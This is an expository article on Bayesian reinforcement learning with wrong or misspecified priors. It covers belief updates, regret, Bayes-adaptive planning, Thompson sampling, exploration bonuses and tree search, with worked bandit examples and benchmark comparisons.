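# Bayesian reinforcement learning when the prior is wrong or the world changes

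## What is a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, and how does it learn?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn to act by trial and error. The agent may be a program, a robot or a rule for assigning patients to treatments. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent has an explicit probability distribution over the environments it might be in. This distribution is called the prior before the agent has any data. As the agent makes observations, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, and it chooses actions with high expected reward under its current beliefs. The agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which the prior gives positive probability or density.

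The approach grew out of medicine and control engineering. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended the use of even meagre data "as a guide to action required before more can be collected". He calculated the probability that one treatment is better than another and proposed using it to set the fraction of patients who receive each. According to the statistician Don Berry in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), Thompson conceded that the scheme was not the best possible, but expected it to spare many patients the inferior treatment. In 1959 Bellman and Kalaba, in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, described a controller whose state includes what it has learned so far. Control engineers, Feldbaum first among them, soon studied the same problem under the name dual control, because a control signal both steers a system and reveals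 how it works. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, developed computational methods for the full Bayesian problem, and Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the field.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, define it by a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. For a delivery robot, the state might be the room it is in and the actions the directions it can drive. $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that driving in direction $a$ from room $s$ lands it in room $s'$, which need not be the room it was heading for. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state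 and action, not on the route the robot took to get there. Ross and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, an assumption that causes a good deal of trouble when the world changes.

The discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of its face value, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. The best achievable value satisfies Bellman's equation,

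$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads.

If the agent knows $T$ and $R$, it can solve this equation by planning, without learning. The best policy that looks only at the current state then does as well as any other (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). An agent that is still learning also needs to remember what it has observed, because the robot's best action in the hallway depends on what it has found out about the hallway.

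In many problems the agent cannot see the state either. Ross and colleagues give the example of a doctor who observes symptoms but not the illness, and who may do best to order another test before treating. The model for this is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and the probability $O(s',a,z)$ of observing $z$ when action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for each state, and revises it after every step:

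$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,z)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. The same scheme covers learning, because we can treat the unknown transition probabilities as a hidden part of the state.

At the other extreme is the bandit, an MDP with a single state. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and each action pulls one of several arms. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* gives the example of a player who has twenty flips to divide between two biased coins and wants to see as many heads as possible. The player's choices don't change the coins, but each flip used to learn about the worse-looking coin leaves one fewer for the better-looking one. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.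 Much of the theory starts with bandits because they involve this trade-off without other complications.

### Bayes' rule by hand

Write $\theta$ for a hypothesis about the environment and $D$ for the data. Bayes' rule is

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(D\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, and the denominator rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a machine pays out either half the time or nine times in ten, and the agent starts by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely. One payout raises the probability of the nine-in-ten hypothesis to $0.45/(0.45+0.25)$, about 0.64. A failure on the next pull lowers it to about 0.26, because a machine that pays out nine times in ten rarely fails.

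More often the success rate $p$ could be anything between 0 and 1. A convenient prior is then a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every rate is equally plausible. Seven successes and three failures have a probability proportional to $p^7(1-p)^3$, and multiplying the flat prior by this gives the density of Beta(8,4), up to a constant. The update simply adds 7 to $\alpha$ and 3 to $\beta$. The new mean is 8/12, or 0.67, slightly below the observed 0.7, and the standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.13. Bellman and Kalaba had already noticed that, once the prior is fixed, the controller needs to store only two integers, the numbers of successes and failures, to keep everything it has learned about $p$.

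The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are pseudo-counts: they act like observations made before the start. After $n$ real observations the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{\alpha+\beta+n}\times(\text{prior mean}) + \frac{n}{\alpha+\beta+n}\times(\text{observed rate}),$$

so a prior with a total of 2 carries little weight against ten observations and a prior with a total of 100 carries a lot. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, explain priors to trial designers in this way, as patients added to the data. Their bookkeeping differs a little, in that they count the flat Beta(1,1) as zero earlier patients.

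For transitions with more than two possible outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose, with one pseudo-count per outcome. For example, when the robot drives forward from the hallway, it may reach the office, stay where it is, or slide into the stairwell. If the counts start at (1, 1, 1) and ten attempts end in the office six times, in the hallway three times and in the stairwell once, the counts become (7, 4, 2). The predicted probabilities are the counts divided by their total of 13, which gives 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. One more slide into the stairwell changes the counts to (7, 4, 3) and raises the predicted probability of another slide to 0.21.

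Every pair of state and action has its own row of counts. Twenty rooms and four directions make 80 rows of 20 counts each, or 1,600 numbers. Most researchers, including Ross and colleagues, assume that the rows are independent, largely because this makes the arithmetic easy. As a result, a robot that skids in one corridor learns nothing about the next. The arithmetic is harder in a POMDP, because the agent does not know which state it was in and so does not know which row to update. Ross and colleagues show that the exact posterior becomes a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions, in which every sequence of states that might have occurred contributes its own set of counts.

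### Measuring what a mistake costs

Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the true environment. If one arm pays 90% of the time and another 50%, an agent that pulls the worse arm 15 times in 100 has an expected regret of 15 × 0.4, or 6 payouts. The rate at which regret grows matters most. An agent that learns the right policy loses less and less per step, but if regret grows in proportion to time, the agent keeps losing reward at the same average rate.

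Regret can be averaged in two ways. Frequentist regret fixes one true environment and averages over chance outcomes and the agent's own randomness. Bayesian regret also averages over environments drawn from the prior. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues stress this distinction, which matters a great deal when the prior may be wrong, because an agent with small Bayesian regret can still do very badly in an environment with low prior probability. If the prior gives an environment probability 0.001, a bound on Bayesian regret guarantees only that the regret in that environment is at most a thousand times the bound.

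Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For the machines that pay out 50% and 90% of the time, it is $\tfrac12(0.4+0.4) = 0.4$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under two outcome distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions.

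Kullback-Leibler divergence measures something closer to evidence. For a true distribution $P$ and a rival $Q$ it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

When the true rate is 50% and the rival is 90%, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51. Swapping the two gives 0.37, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under $Q$ but is possible under $P$. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under them, so $D(P\|Q)$ is the average amount by which an observation moves the log odds towards the truth.

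The same divergence determines how much exploration a bandit requires. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a 1985 result of Lai and Robbins that the unavoidable regret in a bandit grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $T$, at a rate that depends on the divergence $D$ between the arms. In the long run, a method that does well on every such bandit must pull an inferior arm about $(\ln T)/D$ times. Over 10,000 steps, that is roughly 18 pulls for a 50% arm beside a 90% arm, and about 450 for a 50% arm beside a 60% arm. Similar arms take more pulls to tell apart, but each mistaken pull adds less regret.

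### Three ways a prior can be wrong

A wrongly weighted prior includes the truth but gives it too little probability. For example, an agent might start from Beta(10,90), as if it had seen 90 failures in 100 pulls, when the arm actually succeeds 70% of the time. After seven successes in ten pulls, its estimate is only 0.15, and it needs about 200 pulls in total to reach one half. A prior that looks neutral can also be wrongly weighted. Sokolova and colleagues point out that flat priors on the success rates of a drug and a control imply a standard deviation of about 0.41 for the difference between them, whereas real treatment effects are typically a few percentage points. Independent Dirichlet rows are another example. With positive counts everywhere, they rule out no transition probabilities, but they give very little weight to buildings in which all the corridors are alike.

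A misspecified agent is worse off because its hypothesis class does not contain the true environment. If the agent considers only machines that pay out 50% or 90% of the time and the real one pays out 70% of the time, its posterior is always a mixture of two false hypotheses, however long it plays. An agent whose class does contain the truth is called well-specified, or realizable. Some authors also use "misspecified" for agents with bad prior weights, which is unfortunate because more data can correct those weights but can't add a missing hypothesis.

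A prior may also assume a fixed world when the environment is non-stationary, meaning that its rewards or dynamics change over time. Strictly speaking, this is a case of misspecification, since no fixed environment matches a changing one. It deserves separate treatment because the agent may have been right for a long time, and the data it gathered in that time slows its adjustment to the change. Suppose an arm gives a reward on 80% of its first 1,000 pulls, which takes a flat prior to about Beta(801,201), and the rate then drops to 20%. After another hundred pulls, the agent has seen only 20 more successes, and its estimate is still about 0.75. An agent that started with the flat prior and saw only those last hundred pulls would estimate a rate near 0.2.

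### When data overwhelm the prior

If the world is fixed and the agent's hypotheses include the truth, the effect of a bad prior usually fades. It can fade quickly because the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds. If the agent starts at 999 to 1 in favour of the 90% hypothesis on the machine that pays half the time, the logarithm of those odds is 6.9. Each pull moves the log-odds by 0.51 on average, so the agent returns to even odds after about 14 pulls. Starting at a million to one only doubles that number. Recovery is slower when the hypotheses are harder to tell apart. If the rival hypothesis were 60%, each pull would provide much less evidence, and recovering from 999 to 1 would take about 340 pulls. If the prior probability of the truth is exactly zero, the agent never recovers, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the result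 is always zero.

Joseph Doob proved the general result in 1949. As *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) presents it, if the true parameter is drawn from the agent's prior and independent observations are then generated from it, then under very general conditions the posterior will concentrate around that parameter with probability 1. The guarantee covers only a set of parameters with prior probability 1. For example, an agent whose prior puts all its probability on a single value satisfies the theorem, but it will never learn the true value if that value is a different one.

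How serious this is depends on the class of hypotheses. If the agent has a finite or countable list of hypotheses and gives each one positive probability, the guarantee holds for all of them, because none can fall into a set of probability zero. With a continuum of hypotheses there may be exceptions, and the main complaint against Doob's result, according to *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025), is that it does not identify them. Later theorems impose conditions that one can check for a particular true distribution. The best known, Schwartz's 1965 theorem, is discussed in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016). It requires, among other things, that the prior give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the smooth, finite-dimensional models common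 in practice, Ross and colleagues reduce these conditions to the rule of thumb that the prior should have some density everywhere in the parameter space. Two agents with different priors who see the same data should then end up agreeing, according to a corollary in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022).

The version of Doob's theorem in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) also assumes a static hidden parameter, independent observations, and identifiability, which means that different parameters must produce different distributions of data. A changing world violates the first assumption. The last may not hold for a reinforcement learning agent, because its actions determine which data it gets. Ross and colleagues remark that when several parameters explain the observations equally well, any of them can be used to predict future observations. This is true as long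 as the agent keeps behaving as before, but two models that make the same predictions about everything it currently does can make completely different predictions about what would happen if it did something else.

For example, suppose an agent knows that arm A pays half the time. Arm B pays 80% of the time, but the agent's prior for it is Beta(1,3), which has a mean of 0.25. If the agent always pulls the arm with the higher estimate, it will never pull B. Its belief about B will stay at Beta(1,3), and it will lose an average of 0.3 payouts per step. This prior is neither dogmatic nor misspecified, since it gives positive density to every rate between 0 and 1. Ten pulls of B with eight successes would have raised the estimate to 0.64, above the 0.5 for A.

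Cozzolino and colleagues pointed out in 1965, in a passage that Duff and Barto quote, that if a very good policy looks bad at first, an agent that acts on its current estimates may never collect the information that would correct them. Economists call data that depend on the agent's own choices endogenous, as in the title of Brezzi and Lai (2000), *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*. Whether the prior's influence fades therefore depends as much on the rule for choosing actions as on the prior itself. Thompson sampling draws one environment from the posterior and takes the action that is best in it. It would at first pull arm B about one time in eight, because Beta(1,3) gives a probability of 0.125 that B pays more than half the time.

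## How does the agent decide what to do?

An agent that always pulls the arm with the higher estimate ignores how each pull changes what it will know at the next step. The remedy, which goes back to Bellman and Kalaba's controller, is to include the agent's belief in the state. A pull that gives the agent information then moves it to a different state, so ordinary planning can compare that pull with one that only yields reward.

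### Putting the belief into the state

Ross and colleagues build the model for an agent that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Each state in the model is a hyperstate $(s,\phi)$, which pairs the physical state $s$ with the whole table $\phi$ of Dirichlet pseudo-counts. The actions and rewards are unchanged, and the transition probabilities come from the counts. Suppose the delivery robot is in the hallway, with counts of (7, 4, 2) for office, hallway and stairwell. If it drives forward, it reaches the office with probability 0.54 and the counts become (8, 4, 2). It stays in the hallway with probability 0.31, giving (7, 5, 2), or ends up in the stairwell with probability 0.15, giving (7, 4, 3). Once the robot observes its new location, it can update the counts with certainty.

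This construction is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. The robot doesn't know how the building works, but it does know every transition probability between hyperstates, so Bellman's equation applies:

$$V^*(s,\phi) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\phi^a_{s,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi^a_{s,s''}}\,V^*(s',\phi')\Big].$$

Here $\phi^a_{s,s'}$ is the count for reaching $s'$ from $s$ by action $a$, and $\phi'$ is the table after that count increases by one. The policy that solves the equation is the Bayes-optimal policy. If the rewards are also unknown, the hyperstate includes the belief about them, and $R$ becomes the expected reward under that belief.

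The prime on the last $\phi$ is important because it makes the value of each action include whatever the agent will later gain from having seen the result. The equation therefore needs no extra term to encourage exploration. Without the prime, the agent would plan as if it would never learn anything more.

### One known arm and one unknown arm

Suppose an agent has three pulls left, with no discounting. It knows that one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6, and its belief about the other arm is Beta(1,1), which has a mean of 0.5. If it pulls only the known arm, its expected total reward is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

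Now suppose it tries the unknown arm first, which pays 0.5 on average.

- If the pull fails, the belief becomes Beta(1,2), with a mean of 1/3. The agent does best to spend its last two pulls on the known arm, for 1.2.
- If the pull succeeds, the belief becomes Beta(2,1), with a mean of 2/3, and the agent should pull the unknown arm again. Another success raises the mean to 0.75, so it stays for the last pull. A failure lowers the mean to 0.5, so it goes back to the known arm. These two pulls are worth 2/3 + (2/3)(0.75) + (1/3)(0.6), or about 1.367.

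The whole plan is worth 0.5 + ½(1.367) + ½(1.2), or about 1.783. That is less than 1.8, so the agent never tries the unknown arm.

With four pulls left, the known arm is worth 2.4. If the agent tries the unknown arm and fails, it returns to the known arm, which is worth 1.8 over the remaining three pulls. If it succeeds, those three pulls are worth 2/3 + (2/3)(1.5) + (1/3)(1.2), or about 2.067. The 1.5 is the value of the last two pulls after two successes, 0.75 + (0.75)(0.8) + (0.25)(0.6). Trying the unknown arm first is worth 0.5 + ½(2.067) + ½(1.8), or about 2.433, so the agent now tries it.

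*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) splits the value of a hyperstate into the value of opportunity, which is what the physical state would be worth under the initial beliefs, and the value of information, which is what the agent's experience has added to that. With four pulls left, trying the unknown arm lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.1. A success raises the value of the other three pulls from 1.8 to 2.067 and a failure leaves it at 1.8, so the information is worth 0.133 on average and the net gain is 0.033. With three pulls left, the information is worth only 0.083, which is less than the 0.1 lost.

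In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, information has value only if it can lead to more reward. Lidayan and colleagues contrast this with programs that receive a bonus for seeing things they failed to predict. Such a program can get stuck watching a television that changes channels at random, because it can't predict the next channel and so keeps receiving the bonus.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

The two-arm problem was easy because only a handful of beliefs were possible. The robot with twenty rooms and four directions has up to 80 combinations of action and outcome at each step, so planning ten steps ahead means considering about $10^{19}$ sequences. Many of these lead to the same counts, but merging them gave only a marginal improvement when Guez, Silver and Dayan tried it in their planner (*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, 2012). If observations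 or actions are continuous, each point in the tree has infinitely many branches (*Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, 2009).

Bandits are the main exception. In a discounted bandit with independent arms, the agent can compute a Gittins index for each arm separately, and always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. An arm's index is the payout rate at which the agent would be indifferent between that arm and an arm known to pay that rate. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) notes that this solution does not extend to problems with several states.

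Planning is also easier if the agent will soon resolve its uncertainty about the environment. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) measures this by the information horizon, the number of steps until no uncertainty remains and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Grouping similar beliefs together can shorten this horizon, but the resulting plan is only approximately right. Most practical methods simplify the problem more drastically.

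### Acting on one sample from the posterior

Thompson sampling replaces the search over future beliefs with a single random draw. For an MDP, the usual version is posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP from its posterior, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior. Keeping one draw for the whole episode matters because the agent may need twenty consistent steps to reach an unexplored room. Ross and colleagues observe that how long the agent keeps a sample limits how long its exploratory trajectories can be.

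Thompson sampling explores because an uncertain posterior produces varied samples, and it explores less as the samples come to agree. It does not calculate the value of the information it would gain. In the two-arm problem, Beta(1,1) gives the unknown arm a 0.4 probability of having a success rate above 0.6, so a Thompson sampler tries it first 40% of the time, whether it has four pulls left or four thousand. It chooses the same way on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. Over four pulls, its expected total reward is about 2.325, compared with 2.433 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 2.4 for an agent that never explores.

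Thompson sampling also never takes an action that is useful only for the information it gives. Suppose the robot could spend one step reading a floor plan. A robot that already knew the building would never do this, so reading the plan is not the best action in any MDP the agent might draw. A Bayes-optimal robot would read the plan if it expected to avoid enough wrong turns to make up for the delay.

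Posterior sampling (PSRL) does much better in longer problems. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) traces the bounds on its Bayesian regret from small MDPs, in 2013, to continuous control, and extends them to unbounded state spaces. Belomestny and colleagues describe later variants that add optimism to obtain tight worst-case bounds as well. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether plain PSRL has minimax-optimal Bayesian regret under an arbitrary joint prior. Minimax-optimal means, roughly, that no method can guarantee slower growth of regret across all the problems in the class.

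The agent can also do without a model by keeping a Gaussian posterior over the long-run value of each action in each state and sampling from it. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) proves that, with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in all, the regret of this method grows no faster than $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The known lower bound is $H\sqrt{SAT}$, so doing without a model increases regret by at most a factor of $H$. All of this assumes that the agent can draw from the exact posterior, which is rarely possible with large models.

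### Optimism and uncertainty bonuses

Another shortcut is optimism in the face of uncertainty, where the agent acts as if the environment were as good as the evidence allows. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that this works because the agent either collects the reward, if the optimistic model is right, or gets data that correct the model. RMAX, a well-known algorithm of this kind, treats every action as if it earned the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it often enough.

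Optimistic agents tend to explore more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Suppose the agent in the two-arm problem judges the unknown arm by the 95th percentile of its belief. That percentile is 0.95 at the start, 0.78 after one failure and 0.63 after two, so the agent gives up on the arm only after three failures in a row. The Bayes-optimal agent with four pulls gives up after one failure. Guez and colleagues found that algorithms like BOSS, which draws several MDPs from the posterior and combines them optimistically, are robust but tend to over-explore.

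One can also plan in the mean MDP, whose transition probabilities are the averages under the current posterior. This amounts to leaving the prime off $\phi$ in the Bellman equation. Planning becomes cheap, but the agent no longer sees any value in learning, so the designer has to put some back by hand. Kolter and Ng's method, the Bayesian Exploration Bonus or BEB, adds

$$\frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)}$$

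to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, where $\alpha_0(s,a)$ is the total of the pseudo-counts for that pair. They prove that, with $\beta = 2H^2$ for a planning horizon of $H$ steps, BEB comes within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value on all but a polynomial number of steps. The polynomial is $|S||A|H^6/\epsilon^2$, up to a constant and a logarithm. For the robot, with $H = 10$ and $\epsilon = 1$, that is 80 million steps. The bonus in the theorem is also enormous: an action with a total count of 20 gets about 9.5 extra, when no real reward exceeds 1. In practice people tune $\beta$ to much smaller values, and Guez and colleagues complain that early behaviour is very sensitive to the exact choice.

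A more recent method changes how the bonus enters the reward. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, argue that adding a bonus to an estimated reward is risky while the estimate is itself unreliable, because the error spreads through the whole plan. Their agent also plans in the mean MDP, but with the reward

$$r(s,a) = (1-P_U)\,\hat r(s,a) + P_U\,\mathcal{E}(s,a), \qquad P_U = \frac{\mathcal{E}(s,a)}{\mathcal{E}_{\max}},$$

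where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the posterior still disagrees with itself about that action. Say that $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ is 1. For an action about which the agent is completely uncertain, the reward used in planning is 1, whether the estimate is 0.9 or 0.2. Once $\mathcal{E}$ has fallen to 0.1, the two estimates give 0.82 and 0.19, and the agent goes almost entirely by what it has learned.

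Ma and Lee prove that for a broad class of priors, including Dirichlet priors on transitions with Normal priors on rewards, the regret is nearly minimax-optimal. "Nearly" means that the regret matches the lower bound only after about $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 320,000 for the robot with $\gamma = 0.9$. They also report that the method can fail in a two-armed bandit, where a confidently wrong prior makes $\mathcal{E}$ low from the start and the agent can then keep pulling the worse arm indefinitely.

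Their experiments compare the main shortcuts on two standard tasks of 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs. Chain has five states in a row, with unreliable moves and the large reward at the far end. Loop has two circuits, one giving a reward of 2 per lap and the other a reward of 1.

| Method | Source of exploration | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | Mean MDP, reward weighted by uncertainty | 3,473 | 395 |
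| BEB | Mean MDP plus a bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| PSRL | One sample from the posterior | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX | Optimism about untried actions | 3,090 | 394 |
| Mean MDP | None | 3,078 | 233 |

A lap takes five steps, so an agent that knew which circuit was better would collect 400 on Loop, and one that stayed on the worse circuit would collect 200. The plain mean MDP scored 233, so most of its runs probably settled on the worse circuit. The differences at the top of the table are small. On Chain, an older method with a variance-based bonus scored 3,465, which is within one standard error (16) of EUBRL's score.

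The methods differ more clearly on harder tasks. In DeepSea, a grid of $N$ by $N$ cells, the agent must move right at every step to reach the reward, and each move right carries a small penalty. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in $2^N$ episodes. Most methods solved the deterministic version, but PSRL scaled badly as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suspect that it resamples too often and so keeps exploring when it should have stopped. In the noisy version, a more exploratory setting of EUBRL solved every instance they tried.

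The prior mattered too. Ma and Lee tested LazyChain, a long corridor where standing still carries no penalty and the better reward lies at one end. They replaced the separate Dirichlet row for each state with a single set of counts shared by all states, so what the agent learned in one state informed its predictions about the others. The agent then needed fewer steps and succeeded more often.

### Searching the tree of beliefs

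Tree search comes closest to solving the Bayes-adaptive MDP itself. The best-known algorithm is Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), by Guez and colleagues. Before each real action, the agent runs many simulations from its current hyperstate, each in a single MDP drawn from the posterior. Inside the tree, it favors actions that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When a simulation leaves the tree, a simple default policy finishes it, and the agent uses the total reward to update the average for every action along the path. After all the simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

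BAMCP plans for its own learning without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. In the two-arm problem, each simulation draws a payout rate for the unknown arm uniformly between 0 and 1. High rates produce more successes, so among the simulations in which the first pull succeeds, the average rate is 2/3, the mean of the Beta(2,1) posterior after one success. In the same way, the rates in the simulations that reach any point in the tree follow the correct posterior for that point. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), $K$ simulations of $T$ steps need about $K$ samples and one belief update, while a direct approach would need about $KT$ samples and many updates. BAMCP also draws only the transition probabilities that a simulation uses, which saves a lot of computation in a large building.

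Unlike a Thompson sampler, BAMCP would read the floor plan, because in some of its simulations the agent reads the plan first and then does better in the sampled building. Guez and colleagues prove that its values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. With at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, it scored 965 on a maze task, against 671 for an improved version of BOSS and 185 for BEB. On a ten-by-ten grid it scored 33, and the next best method scored 22. On the double loop, however, it scored 388, slightly above BEB but below the 395 that EUBRL later reached without searching over beliefs. Search helps most where a long sequence of informed choices leads to the reward. It takes computing time at every step, and with few simulations the agent may miss a benefit deep in the search tree.

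Recent work extends the search to larger problems and other kinds of goal. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) applies it to tasks such as reaching one place and then another without entering a third. The hyperstate also records how far the task has progressed, and a simulation stops as soon as success is impossible. The new planner satisfied such specifications clearly more often than ordinary BAMCP. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines search with neural networks that learn to approximate the belief and the policy. More search helped considerably in a small grid world but slightly hurt performance on a function-optimisation task. The comparison method, a network trained without search, failed to learn at all, possibly because of poor tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much search adds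 to a network that works.

### What Bayes-optimality promises

For a prior $p(M)$ over environments, write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, including everything it loses while learning. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises

$$\sum_M p(M)\,J_M(\pi),$$

with an integral in place of the sum for a continuum of environments. No policy, however clever, has a higher average when the environments really do come from $p$. That is the entire promise. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) warns that the Bayes-optimal policy need not be the best policy for the true MDP.

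The two-arm problem with four pulls shows how little an average says about any one case. If the unknown arm really pays at rate $p$, the Bayes-optimal policy earns an expected total of

$$1.8 + 0.4p + 0.4p^2 + 0.4p^3 + p^4.$$

At $p = 0.9$ the policy's expected total reward is 3.43, well above the 2.4 from the known arm. At $p = 0.3$ it is 1.97. The policy does worse than staying with the known arm whenever $p$ is below 0.6, and the agent's prior gives this a 60% probability. The policy is still optimal under that prior because the gains when $p$ is above 0.6 outweigh the losses when it is below.

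The Bayes-optimal policy may never settle on the best arm, even with unlimited pulls. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent tries the unknown arm and, if the first pull fails, returns to the known arm permanently. An unknown arm that pays 90% of the time fails on the first pull one time in ten, and the agent loses an average of 0.3 payouts per step from then on. Leaving is still optimal under the agent's prior, because one failure makes such a good arm unlikely and discounting reduces the benefit of finding out.

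Kolter and Ng prove a more general result about exploration bonuses that shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the rate at which the error in an estimate from $n$ observations shrinks. BEB's bonus is one of these. For any such bonus, there is some MDP in which the agent has more than a 15% chance of falling short of the best policy by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps. They conclude that Bayesian exploration itself has the same limitation. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that the Gittins policy may pull the best arm only finitely often, and can do much worse than Thompson sampling over a long horizon when rewards are not discounted.

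Researchers therefore judge an algorithm by how close it comes either to the policy of an agent that knows the true MDP or to the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) calls the first policy "utopic" because no learner can be certain of finding it in a finite number of steps, whereas the Bayes-optimal policy is only hard to compute. But an algorithm that is close to Bayes-optimal can still perform poorly if the prior is wrong. Suppose the agent with four pulls starts from Beta(2,2) instead of Beta(1,1), as if it had already seen one success and one failure. The mean is still 0.5, but trying the unknown arm is now worth about 2.343, less than the 2.4 from the known arm, so the Bayes-optimal agent never tries the unknown arm.

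## How much reward does a slightly wrong prior cost?

Suppose the unknown arm's payout rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the agent starts with a Beta(2,2) prior. With four pulls left, it stays with the known arm and earns 2.4, while an agent with the right prior earns 2.433 on average. The wrong prior reduces the average reward by about 1%, even though the two priors are quite far apart, with a total variation distance of 0.19.

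A general answer has to cover every prior and every set of arms. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved one for Thompson sampling. An environment comes from the true prior $P$, and the agent acts in it for $H$ steps using another prior $P'$. If $R(P,P')$ is the expected total reward, then

$$R(P,P) - R(P,P') \le 2H^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\,B,$$

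where TV is the total variation distance and $B$ is the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of the best and worst arms. The number of arms doesn't matter, nor does the shape of the priors. $P'$ may be wrongly weighted or may leave out some environments altogether. The comparison is with Thompson sampling under the right prior, so the bound leaves out whatever that agent also loses while it learns.

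### Why the horizon enters squared

Let $\epsilon$ denote the distance between the priors. The proof starts with the probability that the two agents end up with different histories. In the same environment, their histories can diverge only when they choose different actions. Thompson sampling bases each action on one draw from the posterior, so the distance between the two agents' action probabilities is at most the distance between their posteriors.

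The next step is to bound the distance between the posteriors, which can be large after some histories. Suppose an arm gives a reward 90% of the time in 1% of environments and 10% of the time in the rest, while the wrong prior assigns probability 1 to the 10% rate. The distance between the priors is 0.01. After three rewards in a row, the agent with the right prior gives the 90% hypothesis a probability of 0.88, and the other agent still gives it zero. But this history occurs less than 1% of the time, and the average distance after three pulls is still 0.01. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in general, this average is at most twice the initial distance.

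Each step therefore adds at most $2\epsilon$ to the probability that the histories differ, and $H$ steps add at most $2H\epsilon$. If they differ, the agent loses at most $B$ on each of $H$ steps. One factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make a different choice, and the other from the number of steps that choice might affect.

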